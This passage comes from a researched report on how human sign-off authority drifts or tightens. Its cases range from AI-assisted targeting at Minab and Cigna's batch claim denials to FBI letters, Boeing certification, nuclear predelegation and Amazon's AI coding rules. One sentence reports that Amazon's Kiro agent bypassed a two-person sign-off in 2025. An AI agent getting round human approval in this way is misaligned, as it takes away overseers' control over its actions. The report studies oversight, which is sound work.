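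American forces made a similar mistake long before they had such tools. In May 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after their databases did not show that the embassy had moved. Old data and weak checking can cause a disaster without AI.

Other reports give AI a larger role. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. In October, DeCamp relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's inquiry blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI. This is a second-hand account of an unpublished document, but it describes the finished inquiry, whereas the denials came less than three weeks after the strike.

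The two explanations can be combined. People let the record go out of date, and software that assembles target lists in minutes may then have put it into a strike plan before anyone rechecked it. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the use of old data was preventable, because such platforms can flag the age of their data and prompt users to verify it. CNN's reporting suggests that the software did flag the old data and that the commanders overrode the warning. If so, "overreliance on AI" is a misleading description of the last step.

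An American official told CNN that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). This fits the satellite images, in which the school had been visibly separate for about ten years. It also makes it harder to blame the war's pace alone, because analysts had missed the change during years when nobody was rushing them.

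### Fewer people to check, and less to learn from

The Pentagon also had far fewer staff to catch such errors. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut its civilian-protection teams by 90%, according to NPR's report on Michigan Public (2026). Those teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military and list places not to strike, including schools. The cuts came alongside the lapse in funding for civilian-harm records that the inspector general reported.

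A full team might have noticed the school, but the record was already wrong when those teams were at full strength, and they had not corrected it. The cuts removed one of the overlapping safeguards that might have caught the error.

The military also made it hard for its own officers to learn from the mistake. It normally reviews a strike in three stages, and within a week the first two had indicated that the United States was responsible for hitting the school. In the third, analysts study all the available images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. The official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it, but one of the sources replied that both could have gone ahead at the same time. The sources also said that Central Command had restricted the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers while other commanders were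 still launching strikes.

A general from outside Central Command led that inquiry and submitted a first version in April 2026. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the strike may have been a war crime (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). In mid-October, officials said that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but that Hegseth's advisers had told Pentagon staff the public would not see it before the elections of 3 November. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December.

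Most of the published evidence on who approved the strike, and why, therefore comes from anonymous officials. They agree that the data were old. The inquiry's report could settle what the warnings looked like, how many targets had them, who bypassed them and what part Maven played.

### Which forms of loosening the cases show

| Case | What loosened |
|---|---|
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | One choice of mode covered many launches, crews trusted the software, and in automatic mode the machine fired by default |
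| Counter-drone guidance, 2025 | More officials and local commanders could decide, and their permission covered more kinds of drone |
| Israeli order, 2023 | The approver's rank fell and the threshold for asking a higher one rose |
| Lavender | By the officers' account, each target got less examination and software did more of the choosing |
| American strikes in Iran, 2026 | People kept the final decision, but the number of targets left less time for each |
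| Minab | Senior officers kept the decision but skipped an examination that the system had called for |

Only part of this is drift, in the sense of many small changes. The Israeli military loosened its rules with a single order, and the American guidance on drones was also a deliberate decision. The closest example is the school's record, which nobody chose to leave out of date. It became less accurate each time the site changed and nobody entered the change. The commanders' approval in 2026 depended on an examination of the building that was at least ten years old.

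## How has sign-off weakened in companies and government agencies?

Most approvals outside the armed forces concern money, legal documents or safety certificates. Companies and agencies usually write down who may give approval, and courts, journalists and inspectors can sometimes compare those rules with what people did.

### How a spending limit works

A *delegation-of-authority schedule* lists who may commit an organisation to what. The example below is invented. Its last column shows what each upper limit would be worth after 24 years of 3% inflation, in prices from the year the company set it.

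| Purchase | Approver | Upper limit after 24 years, in original prices |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £1,000 | Team leader | £490 |
| £1,000 to £10,000 | Department head | £4,900 |
| £10,000 to £250,000 | Finance director | £123,000 |
| Above £250,000 | Board | None |

Real approval schedules look similar. The lowest band in Hamilton College's *Approval Levels for the Procurement of Goods, Services, and Service Contracts* ends at $1,500. Under SPU's *Purchasing Authority Thresholds*, the university president can approve capital projects of any size, but the trustees must first agree to those above $250,000, and nobody may approve their own request. Purdue University's *Signature Delegation Introduction* also requires that a delegate know the activity and already be involved in it.

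A fixed limit gets stricter as prices rise. After 24 years, the finance director in the table has to approve purchases that would once have cost £4,900 and gone to a department head. The director's queue grows, and eventually someone proposes a higher limit. Raising the limit in line with prices keeps the control as strict as before, but the payments company in the earlier example went much further. It raised its limit from £10,000 to £25,000 over four years, when 3% inflation would have justified only about £11,300.

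It is harder to judge whether growth justifies a higher limit. If the company's turnover is two and a half times what it was, losing £25,000 hurts it no more than losing £10,000 once did. But if it grew by making more payments of the same size, raising the limit also means the director sees a smaller share of its spending.

Staff can get around a limit without changing it, most simply by splitting a purchase. *Split Purchases*, from the Office of the State Controller, gives the example of an employee who needs two $3,500 computers when anything above $5,000 requires a purchase order. Ordering them separately would keep each order below the limit, but the controller treats this as a violation if the employee knew from the start that the agency needed both. Under LSU's *Split Purchasing*, a department that splits invoices may have to pay from non-university funds and can lose its purchasing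 authority. Some staff still split purchases despite such rules. A frequently asked question on the University of Guelph's finance site comes from someone who knows about the ban and knows that colleagues ignore it (*The Directive says we must not split one purchase into several purchases*).

A framework contract has a similar effect within the rules. It fixes prices and terms with one supplier for several years, and staff place orders under it. Suppose the board in the table approves a £300,000 framework for laptops. If staff order £900 of equipment at a time, team leaders can approve all of it. The board has examined the supplier and the price, but nobody senior examines whether the company needs each laptop. This standing permission is reasonable if someone tracks the total. If there is no cap, the company can spend £600,000 without any order reaching a department head.

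### One man's signature on 10,000 foreclosure documents

In many American states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. The mortgage servicer, which collects the payments, supports the case with an affidavit from someone who swears to personal knowledge of the facts. The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes *robo-signing* as having a few people sign huge numbers of these documents.

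The housing crash overwhelmed mortgage servicers with foreclosure paperwork, according to Marketplace's *"Robo-signing" comes under scrutiny* (2010). Jeffrey Stephan headed the document team at GMAC Mortgage, part of Ally Financial. His job was to read the documents to check that they were accurate and legally justified (ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*).

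In a June 2010 deposition for a Maine case, Stephan testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. According to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, neither he nor his team verified the information, and he signed without the notary that courts required. A full-time month has about 168 working hours, so 10,000 documents would have left him at most about a minute for each.

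Beth Ann Cottrell, an employee of another servicer, Chase, described how real authority had moved. She testified that she had no personal knowledge of what she was signing, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge."

One person could not read the files for so many foreclosures, but GMAC could have assigned more people to the job. Spending ten minutes on each of the 10,000 documents a month would have taken about 1,670 hours, or the work of about ten full-time employees. Their pay would have been a small expense for checking documents that can help to take someone's house.

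The company could also have acted sooner. Liddell and Liddell point out in a law review article that Stephan admitted to about 10,000 signatures a month when he testified in a Florida case in December 2009. GMAC was the plaintiff in that case, so its lawyers had access to the testimony nine months before Ally stopped evictions in 23 states in September 2010.

GMAC apologised, but noted that it began foreclosures only after many months of missed payments and had permanently modified more than 220,000 loans since 2008 (National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010)). Many of the affidavits may well have been right about the debt. If so, Stephan could approve them without looking and nearly always be right. But a careful reader could have caught the exceptions, such as cases where the lender had no proof that it owned the mortgage.

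ProPublica found that GMAC was still relying on documents Stephan had signed even after the scandal. In one case, GMAC had no proof that a defunct lender had transferred a mortgage to it, because nobody had ever made the transfer. An employee proposed filing a sworn statement that the transfer document had existed and been lost. In 2012 Ally and four other large servicers settled with the federal government and nearly all the states over their foreclosure practices.

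### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many American states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022.

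The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". According to the former employees ProPublica interviewed, it worked like this:

1. Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which it would pay for each.
2. A computer compared every claim with the list and flagged mismatches.
3. Company doctors signed the resulting denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

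Cost explains this system better than overloaded approvers do. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built it, told ProPublica that a normal denial took so much staff time that Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills without looking. PxDx made a denial almost free. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test, although its staff had acknowledged that this would "create a negative customer experience".

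Cigna had previously paid many of these claims without a doctor looking at them, so it would be misleading to say that a careful review had shrunk to 1.2 seconds. The rule requires a doctor's judgement only for refusals, and Cigna began to refuse claims in bulk without adding doctors to judge them. Even at two minutes each, 300,000 reviews would have taken 10,000 hours.

Cigna also had little chance of learning about mistakes. Its monthly scorecards for medical directors tracked how many cases they had handled. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal. At that rate, if 30,000 of the 300,000 denials were wrong, Cigna would learn of 1,500 of them. One patient who did appeal, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records did not already show a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside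 reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so never denied anyone care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and wrote that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its formal answer to the patients' lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

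Those patients want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in this way. On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of their case go ahead. Cigna had argued that it met its health plans' requirement that a medical director make the decision because medical directors used the system. Drozd replied that this would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", even if the director exercised no judgement, and that this conflicted with the plan's plain wording (Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025)).

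But Drozd was ruling on whether the patients had a plausible case, not whether their account was true. Two claims survived, for breach of Cigna's duty to plan members and for unfair competition under California law. He dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs, whose insurance claims had not gone through PxDx. A fourth left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

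By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked that the two remaining plaintiffs apply in late October to represent the wider group and that Cigna respond in January 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. The documents may show how long the doctors really spent, which would settle the most important factual dispute.

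### The FBI's national security letters

A national security letter is an FBI demand for customer records from a phone company, bank, internet provider or credit agency. No judge approves it, so the FBI's own sign-off matters a great deal. The records can show which numbers somebody called, but not the content of the calls.

Before the September 11 attacks, only a group of senior officials at FBI headquarters could sign these requests for records, and the records had to concern a foreign power or its agent. In October 2001 the Patriot Act allowed the heads of the FBI's 56 field offices to sign, and required only that the records be relevant to an investigation of terrorism or spying. Agents could therefore ask for the records of people they did not suspect of anything.

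Congress later ordered an inquiry, and the results appeared in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007). The FBI's figures were as follows:

| Year | Requests for records |
|---|---|
| 2000 | About 8,500 |
| 2003 | About 39,000 |
| 2004 | About 56,000 |
| 2005 | About 47,000 |

These figures count requests, and one letter can contain many. Nine letters in a single investigation account for 11,100 of the requests in 2004. The figures are also too low. The inspectors found 22% more requests in the case files they read than the FBI's database showed for the same letters.

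Terrorism can't explain the whole increase, although the FBI would have wanted more records after September 11 under any rules. From 2003 to 2005, the FBI made about 36,000 requests in counterintelligence cases, which mainly concern foreign spies. That is about 12,000 a year, more than it had made for all purposes in 2000. The lower standard and the easier sign-off probably both contributed, but they were introduced on the same day, so the totals can't show which mattered more.

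The new procedure still required a supervisor, the field office's lawyer and the deputy head to review a request before the head of the office signed it. The inspectors found seven cases in which these three levels of review had missed an incorrect certification or a letter that asked for records nobody had approved. The lawyers reported to the head of the office, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General later told Congress that some were reluctant to give an independent opinion for fear of antagonising their boss.

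Staff across the whole FBI had reported 26 possible violations involving these letters in three years. The inspectors read 77 case files in four field offices and found 22 more that nobody had reported, spread over 17 of the files. Ten of the 22 were the fault of companies that sent too much or the wrong information, and the inspectors found no deliberate lawbreaking by the FBI. The inspectors had not picked the files at random, so 17 out of 77 is only a rough guide to the rest. They also had no matching sample from before 2001, so nobody can say whether headquarters had made fewer mistakes per letter.

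The worst abuse took place at headquarters, where one unit sent at least 739 "exigent letters" to three phone companies between March 2003 and December 2005, asking for records on about 3,000 numbers. The unit claimed in the letters that there was an emergency and that a subpoena was on its way, but many of the letters involved no emergency. The inspectors checked the first 25 letters in a random sample and could not confirm, for any of them, that someone had requested a subpoena beforehand. None of the signers, some of whom were analysts, had authority to sign a national security letter.

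The unit had copied the letter from the New York office, which used it in the criminal investigation of the September 11 hijackers. The head of the unit said he approved it because a phone company had accepted such letters before and one of the company's analysts had told him they were "approved by the lawyers" (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2010). He did not ask the FBI's own lawyers. His reasoning is a clear example of the process Vaughan described at NASA, in which people take an earlier exception as proof that the next one is acceptable.

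Delay was part of the reason. The unit's staff complained that ordinary letters could take weeks. When the FBI's lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004, they offered to assign people to process the unit's requests quickly, but the unit never accepted. The lawyers kept advising the unit for nearly two years without stopping the practice.

After the 2007 report, FBI director Robert Mueller tightened internal controls, banned some of the practices and ordered a rapid inspection, according to an official response quoted in beSpacific's *DOJ OIG Report Documents FBI Underreporting Use of National Security Letter*. The field offices kept the power to sign. FBI staff had told the inspectors that national security letters were "indispensable", and the inspectors mainly criticized weak checking. *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008) found that the field lawyers still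 reported to the officials whose requests they reviewed.

### Letting Boeing certify its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets some manufacturers do part of its work. At Boeing, a unit of company employees represents the FAA. Its tasks have included issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm at the end of production that an individual aircraft is safe to fly. Boeing employees acting for the FAA also helped approve the 737 MAX's design.

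Delegation saves the regulator time and draws on people who know the aircraft well. It also weakens the separation that Fama and Jensen recommended, because the company that wants to deliver an aircraft employs the people who can block its delivery.

The FAA stopped letting Boeing certify its own 737 MAX jets as airworthy in 2019, after a Lion Air jet and an Ethiopian Airlines jet had crashed, and did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. Investigators blamed the 737 MAX crashes on new software that Boeing had developed for that model (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Every correctly built 737 MAX had the same software. A final inspection checks whether an aircraft was built to the approved design, so it could not have revealed that the design was dangerous. An outside inspector at the end of the line made more sense for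 the 787, where the problem was production quality.

Even then, the last signature protects only against faults that an inspector can find at that stage. In January 2024 a panel flew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air. The FAA's own inspectors had passed the aircraft, because the agency had been issuing every certificate for that model since 2019. Afterwards the FAA limited Boeing to 38 of these jets a month, regardless of who signed the certificates.

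The FAA returned the authority in two stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took alternate weeks issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch critical assembly stages and check that Boeing's employees could report safety problems without fear (FAA, 2025). On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the authority for all aircraft of both types. By that summer, the monthly limit on the 737 MAX had risen to 47.

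The alternating weeks allowed a direct comparison between two approvers, which the other three cases lacked. Inspections by Boeing and the FAA produced comparable findings about production quality, according to FAA (2026). Because both checked the same production line over the same eight months, differences in the difficulty of the work are unlikely to have distorted the result much.

The comparison has limits, though. Boeing's inspectors knew that the regulator was watching and that the company's authority depended on the outcome, so they may have been unusually careful. Similar findings could also mean that both sides missed the same faults. And the FAA announced its conclusion without saying how many defects each side found. Now that the trial is over, a few unannounced weeks of FAA inspections each year would show whether the two still agree.

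### Where volume was the result of looser approval

The approver's rank fell most clearly at the FBI, where the signature passed from headquarters to the field offices. The FAA delegated the decision to another organisation, then took it back and tested the arrangement before delegating it again. At GMAC and Cigna, the official approver stayed the same but reviewed less before signing, and at Cigna reviewed almost nothing if former employees' accounts are right. The standard for approval also changed at the FBI, by law, and at Cigna, where a match with a list replaced a doctor's opinion of the patient.

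Of the four, only robo-signing looks much like the crowded queue described earlier, in which requests pile up and the approver stops reading. Even there, a modest amount of hiring would have solved the problem. At Cigna and the FBI, much of the volume came after approval had become easier. PxDx created denials that would have cost too much to process before, and the Patriot Act allowed requests that agents could not make before. More staff would help, but the people in charge had chosen a process that made so many decisions easy. Anyone who saw only the later figures, such as 121,000 claims for one doctor, might miss that choice and blame overload.

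The order matters for predicting drift, because an organisation can see the danger in its backlog if volume rises first. When approval becomes easier first, there may never be a backlog, since the new process handles every request as it arrives. Cigna's doctors, for example, were not falling behind.

The people hurt by the mistakes were also unlikely to object. Many patients paid small bills without appealing, and people whose phone records the FBI collected usually didn't know. The first three practices became public only through a homeowner's lawyers, journalists and an inquiry ordered by Congress, although lawyers for GMAC and the FBI had already had the evidence for months or years.

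## When has approval authority moved back up?

Approval authority can return to a higher level and stay there for a while. The FAA took back the job of signing Boeing's certificates and kept it for years before returning it to the company. The strongest counterexample to a one-way drift is the authority to use nuclear weapons. American presidents gave some commanders permission to use them without asking, and later presidents narrowed that permission and apparently ended it.

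### Permission to start a nuclear war

The first order to use atomic bombs gave the military standing permission to keep using them. On 25 July 1945, the US Army directed General Carl Spaatz to bomb one of four Japanese cities after about 3 August, and to drop more bombs "as soon as made ready". The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff had approved the text. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) found strong signs that President Harry Truman had no part in issuing it. Truman took control of any further use that August. In 1948 his National Security Council put in writing that the president would decide on the use of atomic weapons, because Truman wanted to guard against overzealous generals.

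Dwight Eisenhower delegated some of this authority. In April 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In late 1959 he approved broader instructions for the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The country had almost no early warning of an attack and no efficient way to send the president's orders to its forces, so a Soviet bomb might kill the president, the only person who could grant permission, before a request reached him.

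Burr (2001) published Eisenhower's instructions, parts of which are still secret, in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. A commander could use nuclear weapons without the president's approval only after a major attack on the United States or major American forces, and only if there was no time or no way to reach him. The permission lapsed as soon as contact was restored.

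Eisenhower worked hard to keep the delegation of nuclear authority narrow. He told officials in 1958 that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. But the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear attacks on American forces abroad from conventional ones, so the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war if Soviet tanks had overwhelmed those forces in West Germany.

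The permission may also have spread further down than Eisenhower intended. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, said in 1977 that some field commanders as junior as major had held it, according to NZPA's *Minor officers ’had N-attack authority’*. The published instructions don't confirm his claim.

### How long it lasted

In January 1961, John F. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate who faced a large Russian attack and couldn't reach the president might start a "thermonuclear holocaust" on his own, according to the National Security Archive. Kennedy kept the Eisenhower-era instructions that allowed this, and they were in force during the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said he feared that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. But in March 1964 McNamara recommended that Lyndon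 Johnson renew the instructions. Johnson did, noting that they were "basically the same" as those Eisenhower had approved and Kennedy had continued. Vaughan found a similar habit at NASA, where managers judged a risk against what they had already accepted.

The first known cut to what commanders could do without the president came in October 1968. Until then, if the president died or disappeared during an attack, their instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever country was responsible and even if the attack was conventional or an accident. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) quotes President Johnson's national security adviser as saying of these instructions, "This was dangerous." Johnson's advisers, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, unanimously recommended a change. Under the new instructions,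 commanders could still act without the president, but they could limit their response to one country and were to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

It is less clear when advance authority ended. Knight-Boyle writes that the last such formal authority appears to have ended in 1992, when the head of North American air defence lost permission to use low-yield weapons against an attack. If so, advance authority lasted 36 years. But Bruce Blair, a researcher who had studied the subject for years, said in 1998 that it had probably continued "to the present time", although his own evidence stopped with the Reagan administration (Disarmament Diplomacy). A written rule doesn't settle the date either. In August 1987 Ronald Reagan signed *National Security Decision Directive 281*, which put the president in charge of nuclear forces "in no uncertain terms" (Wellerstein 2018), but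 by Knight-Boyle's account the air defence permission lasted about five years longer.

### Coded locks

A president's formal authority over nuclear weapons meant little if soldiers could fire them without an order. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and Bundy were so worried about American weapons in Europe that they stopped sending more to NATO allies until they had plans for locks. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which Kennedy signed on 6 June, ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands.

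His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out how the locks would work. Most bombs and longer-range warheads would get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon from working until someone entered a number. Some bombs would get a simple combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Wiesner estimated the programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. He expected the locks to deter troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or battle, and to give "probably decisive" protection against one deranged individual. They could not fully protect a weapon that somebody had seized and had time to work on.

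Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the numbers for the locks, and that headquarters could restore the old arrangement by releasing them to the officer guarding the weapons. With a lock, control loosens mainly when somebody hands over the number, whereas without one it can loosen because a guard grows careless or a unit gets used to handling live weapons. Locks also reached different forces at very different times, and the Pentagon did not finish fitting coded devices to submarine missiles until 1997.

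Better communications did at least as much as the locks to make central control practical. Once satellites and radar could detect a launch within minutes and secure links could reach the president almost anywhere, there was less reason to let commanders decide alone. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

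The president's control today is still partly formal. Military planners choose the targets and write the strike options in advance, lawyers review them, and in a surprise attack the president would have minutes to pick one. Under Aghion and Tirole's model, the planners would have a good deal of real authority, although they cannot launch anything.

### Strike rules that changed with the president

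Authority to approve killing suspected terrorists outside war zones, in countries such as Somalia and Yemen, has moved both down and up within a few years.

| Rules | Who approved a planned strike |
|---|---|
| In practice, 2011–12 | Seven decision-makers, including the president, any of whom could stop it |
| Barack Obama, May 2013 | The White House approved an operational plan, several departments reviewed each named target, and the president settled disagreements |
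| Donald Trump, 2017 | The White House approved general rules for each country, and commanders chose targets within them |
| Joe Biden, October 2022 | The president approved the names of people whom the military could target |
| Trump, 30 January 2025 | The 2017 rules again |

The account of 2011–12 comes from a leaked military study described in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. The seven included the commander for the region, the CIA's chief in the country and the host government. A senior defence official told CBS News that Biden's policies were "carbon copies" of those from Obama's second term. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* confirms that Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored his own earlier rules. The following month, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders in Africa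 more freedom to choose targets.

Workload doesn't explain these changes well. Trump restored the 2017 rules ten days after taking office, and the number of strike requests can hardly have jumped that quickly. Biden had required White House permission as an interim measure since January 2021, long before he finished his own rules. The three latest changes each reversed a predecessor's policy, which looks much more like politics than a slow buildup of small steps. Obama's tightening in 2013 is the exception, because he was restricting a campaign he had expanded himself, after years of criticism over civilian deaths.

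The officials who favoured looser rules did argue that stricter ones caused delay. The defence official told CBS News that a quicker process might damage terrorist groups faster, but also that it raised the risk of bad decisions and civilian deaths. Each president appears to have weighed delay against those risks differently.

Even under the strict rules, a regional command could normally approve a strike in self-defence without the White House, for example when partner forces were in imminent danger. Talon Anvil reportedly stretched this exception in Syria. Tightening the rules for planned strikes therefore gives commanders more reason to call a strike defensive, so authority may have moved up less in practice than on paper. Loosening the rules doesn't move every decision down. In June 2025, under the looser rules, Trump personally ordered the bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites.

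### Generals watching live video

Authority can also move up without any new rule. A drone can send live video to a headquarters thousands of miles away, where a general can watch the same house as the crew and tell them what to do. This is *remote micromanagement*, in which senior officers use video to direct small units whose own officers would normally decide.

In his 2009 article *Tactical Generals*, the political scientist P. W. Singer describes a four-star general who proudly told him about spending two hours watching a compound on a drone feed. Once the general was satisfied that the people inside were insurgents, he ordered the strike and even chose the size of the bomb.

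This reverses the busy approver's problem, because the general takes over real authority while the junior officer keeps formal authority. It fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that networks linking a firm's sites were associated with less autonomy for plant managers.

Two hours of a general's attention may well have made that strike safer, but few campaigns could spare that much time for each strike. In Raqqa in August 2017, a bomb, missile or shell landed every eight minutes on average, or 180 a day. If each had needed a two-hour review, the coalition would have needed 45 generals working eight-hour shifts. A general who is watching one compound also isn't running the rest of the war. And overhead video can miss people inside a building, such as a family in the basement.

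### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, some customers couldn't check out or see prices on Amazon's website and app. The Financial Times then reported an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, about new limits on how engineers used AI. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) says that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. That would be a clear case of the approver's rank rising after a failure.

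Amazon told Rogelberg it had no such requirement. It said only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI, and none involved code written by AI. Amazon later said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool, and that the company's systems had let the mistake do more damage than it should have.

Amazon may have planned the rule and dropped it, or the reports may have misdescribed a looser proposal. Internal documents show that managers wanted tighter control of some kind. In an early version of one document, Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site (Fortune, 2026, citing CNBC). NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to document each change and get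 two reviews before releasing it.

Two reviews add a signature without requiring a more senior one, and Amazon's Kiro agent had already bypassed a two-person sign-off in 2025.

Ninety days from March would have ended in about mid-June, and Amazon does not appear to have said publicly whether it kept any of the requirements. The pressure for more code continued. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo published that October, senior engineers urged colleagues to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible. They wanted teams to judge themselves by long-term outcomes, but acknowledged that some had instead counted code changes and reviews, which they called deeply flawed measures. A team trying to raise its count of changes has an obvious reason to resent a second review.

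### What moves authority up

When approval authority has moved back up, it has often been after a visible disaster, such as the Boeing crashes or Amazon's outages. But authority has also moved down after disasters. After September 11, Congress let FBI field offices sign national security letters, and within hours of the Hamas attack, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers accept far more civilian deaths. The direction seems to depend on what people think went wrong. They add a higher approver if they blame a careless approval, and remove one if they blame slowness or a failure to act.

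The nuclear case shows that an imagined disaster can be enough to move approval authority back up. No American commander ever used the advance permission, but McNamara and Johnson's advisers could picture one using it by mistake. Most approvers would struggle to get the same attention for a risk that had never caused harm.

Reliable communication allows approval authority to move back up but does not guarantee that it will. Eisenhower could not rely on a message getting through, whereas a modern president usually can. At Minab, senior officers received the warnings because communications were good, but they bypassed those warnings.

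The number of decisions probably matters most. No president has had to decide on a nuclear strike since 1945, so keeping that authority takes no time on an ordinary day. The strikes outside war zones were also few enough for the White House to discuss individual names. If every air strike in Mosul or every code change at Amazon needed approval from the top, the backlog would return within a day.

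Leaders have most reason to pull approval authority back up when the public would hold them responsible no matter who signed. A president, for example, could not plausibly blame a colonel for a nuclear war. When the harm is smaller, fear of blame can instead lead leaders to delegate, because they can then say that somebody else made the decision.

### Do the resets last?

The 2013 tightening lasted about four years, and Biden's October 2022 rules lasted 27 months. The FAA kept full control of the 737 MAX certificates for about six years, then shared the work with Boeing and finally returned it. Amazon's reset had an end date from the beginning. Presidential control of nuclear weapons has lasted much longer, 34 years if advance authority did end in 1992.

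The resets differed in length because they had different purposes, so a short one hasn't necessarily failed. The FAA returned Boeing's authority after a trial, whereas Biden's rules ended because his successor disagreed with them. A reset that fades because reviewers get bored would be better evidence of drift, but nobody announces that kind of change, and none of these cases has public records of how carefully people reviewed each request.

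Two unusual conditions helped approval authority over nuclear weapons move back up and stay there. The locks and communications equipment remained in place when presidents changed, and there were no daily requests to make anyone impatient with the approval process. The strike rules, by contrast, depended on a memorandum that the next president could withdraw with a signature.

### Failures get investigated and successes don't

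Drift may look more common than it is, because most of the detailed accounts begin with a disaster, a lawsuit or a scandal. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 organisations let approval loosen and 800 keep it steady, and that 10% of the first group and 2% of the second have a serious accident. Investigators would study 20 accidents with drift and 16 without, so they would find drift in 56% of their cases, although only 20% of the organisations had drifted. They would correctly conclude that drift was dangerous, since it made accidents five times as likely, but would greatly overestimate how often it happened.

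Tightening can go almost unnoticed. Johnson's change of October 1968 removed the danger of an automatic attack on two countries, but the public learned of it only in 2012, after a nine-year effort to declassify the record. If a commander had followed the old instructions by mistake, any survivors would have studied them closely. A finance director who quietly lowers an approval threshold after a bad quarter leaves even less of a record.

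Reflex approval that never causes a visible accident also stays hidden, which can bias the record the other way. Cigna's batch denials might have remained unknown if former employees had not talked to journalists. The list of upward moves is biased too, because a public reversal after a crash attracts far more attention than a gradual one, and this may make disasters look more necessary for tightening approval than they are.

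A fairer count would select organisations before their outcomes were known and record every change in both directions. The presidential strike rules come close to this for one small area, because each new policy replaced the last and reporters covered them all. From 2013 to 2025, presidents tightened the rules twice and loosened them twice. Yu and colleagues also didn't choose their code reviewers because of an accident, and those reviewers approved more as time went on. The two results are compatible, since the presidents were rewriting a rule in public while the reviewers were working through a queue.

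## What has happened so far to human approval of AI agents?

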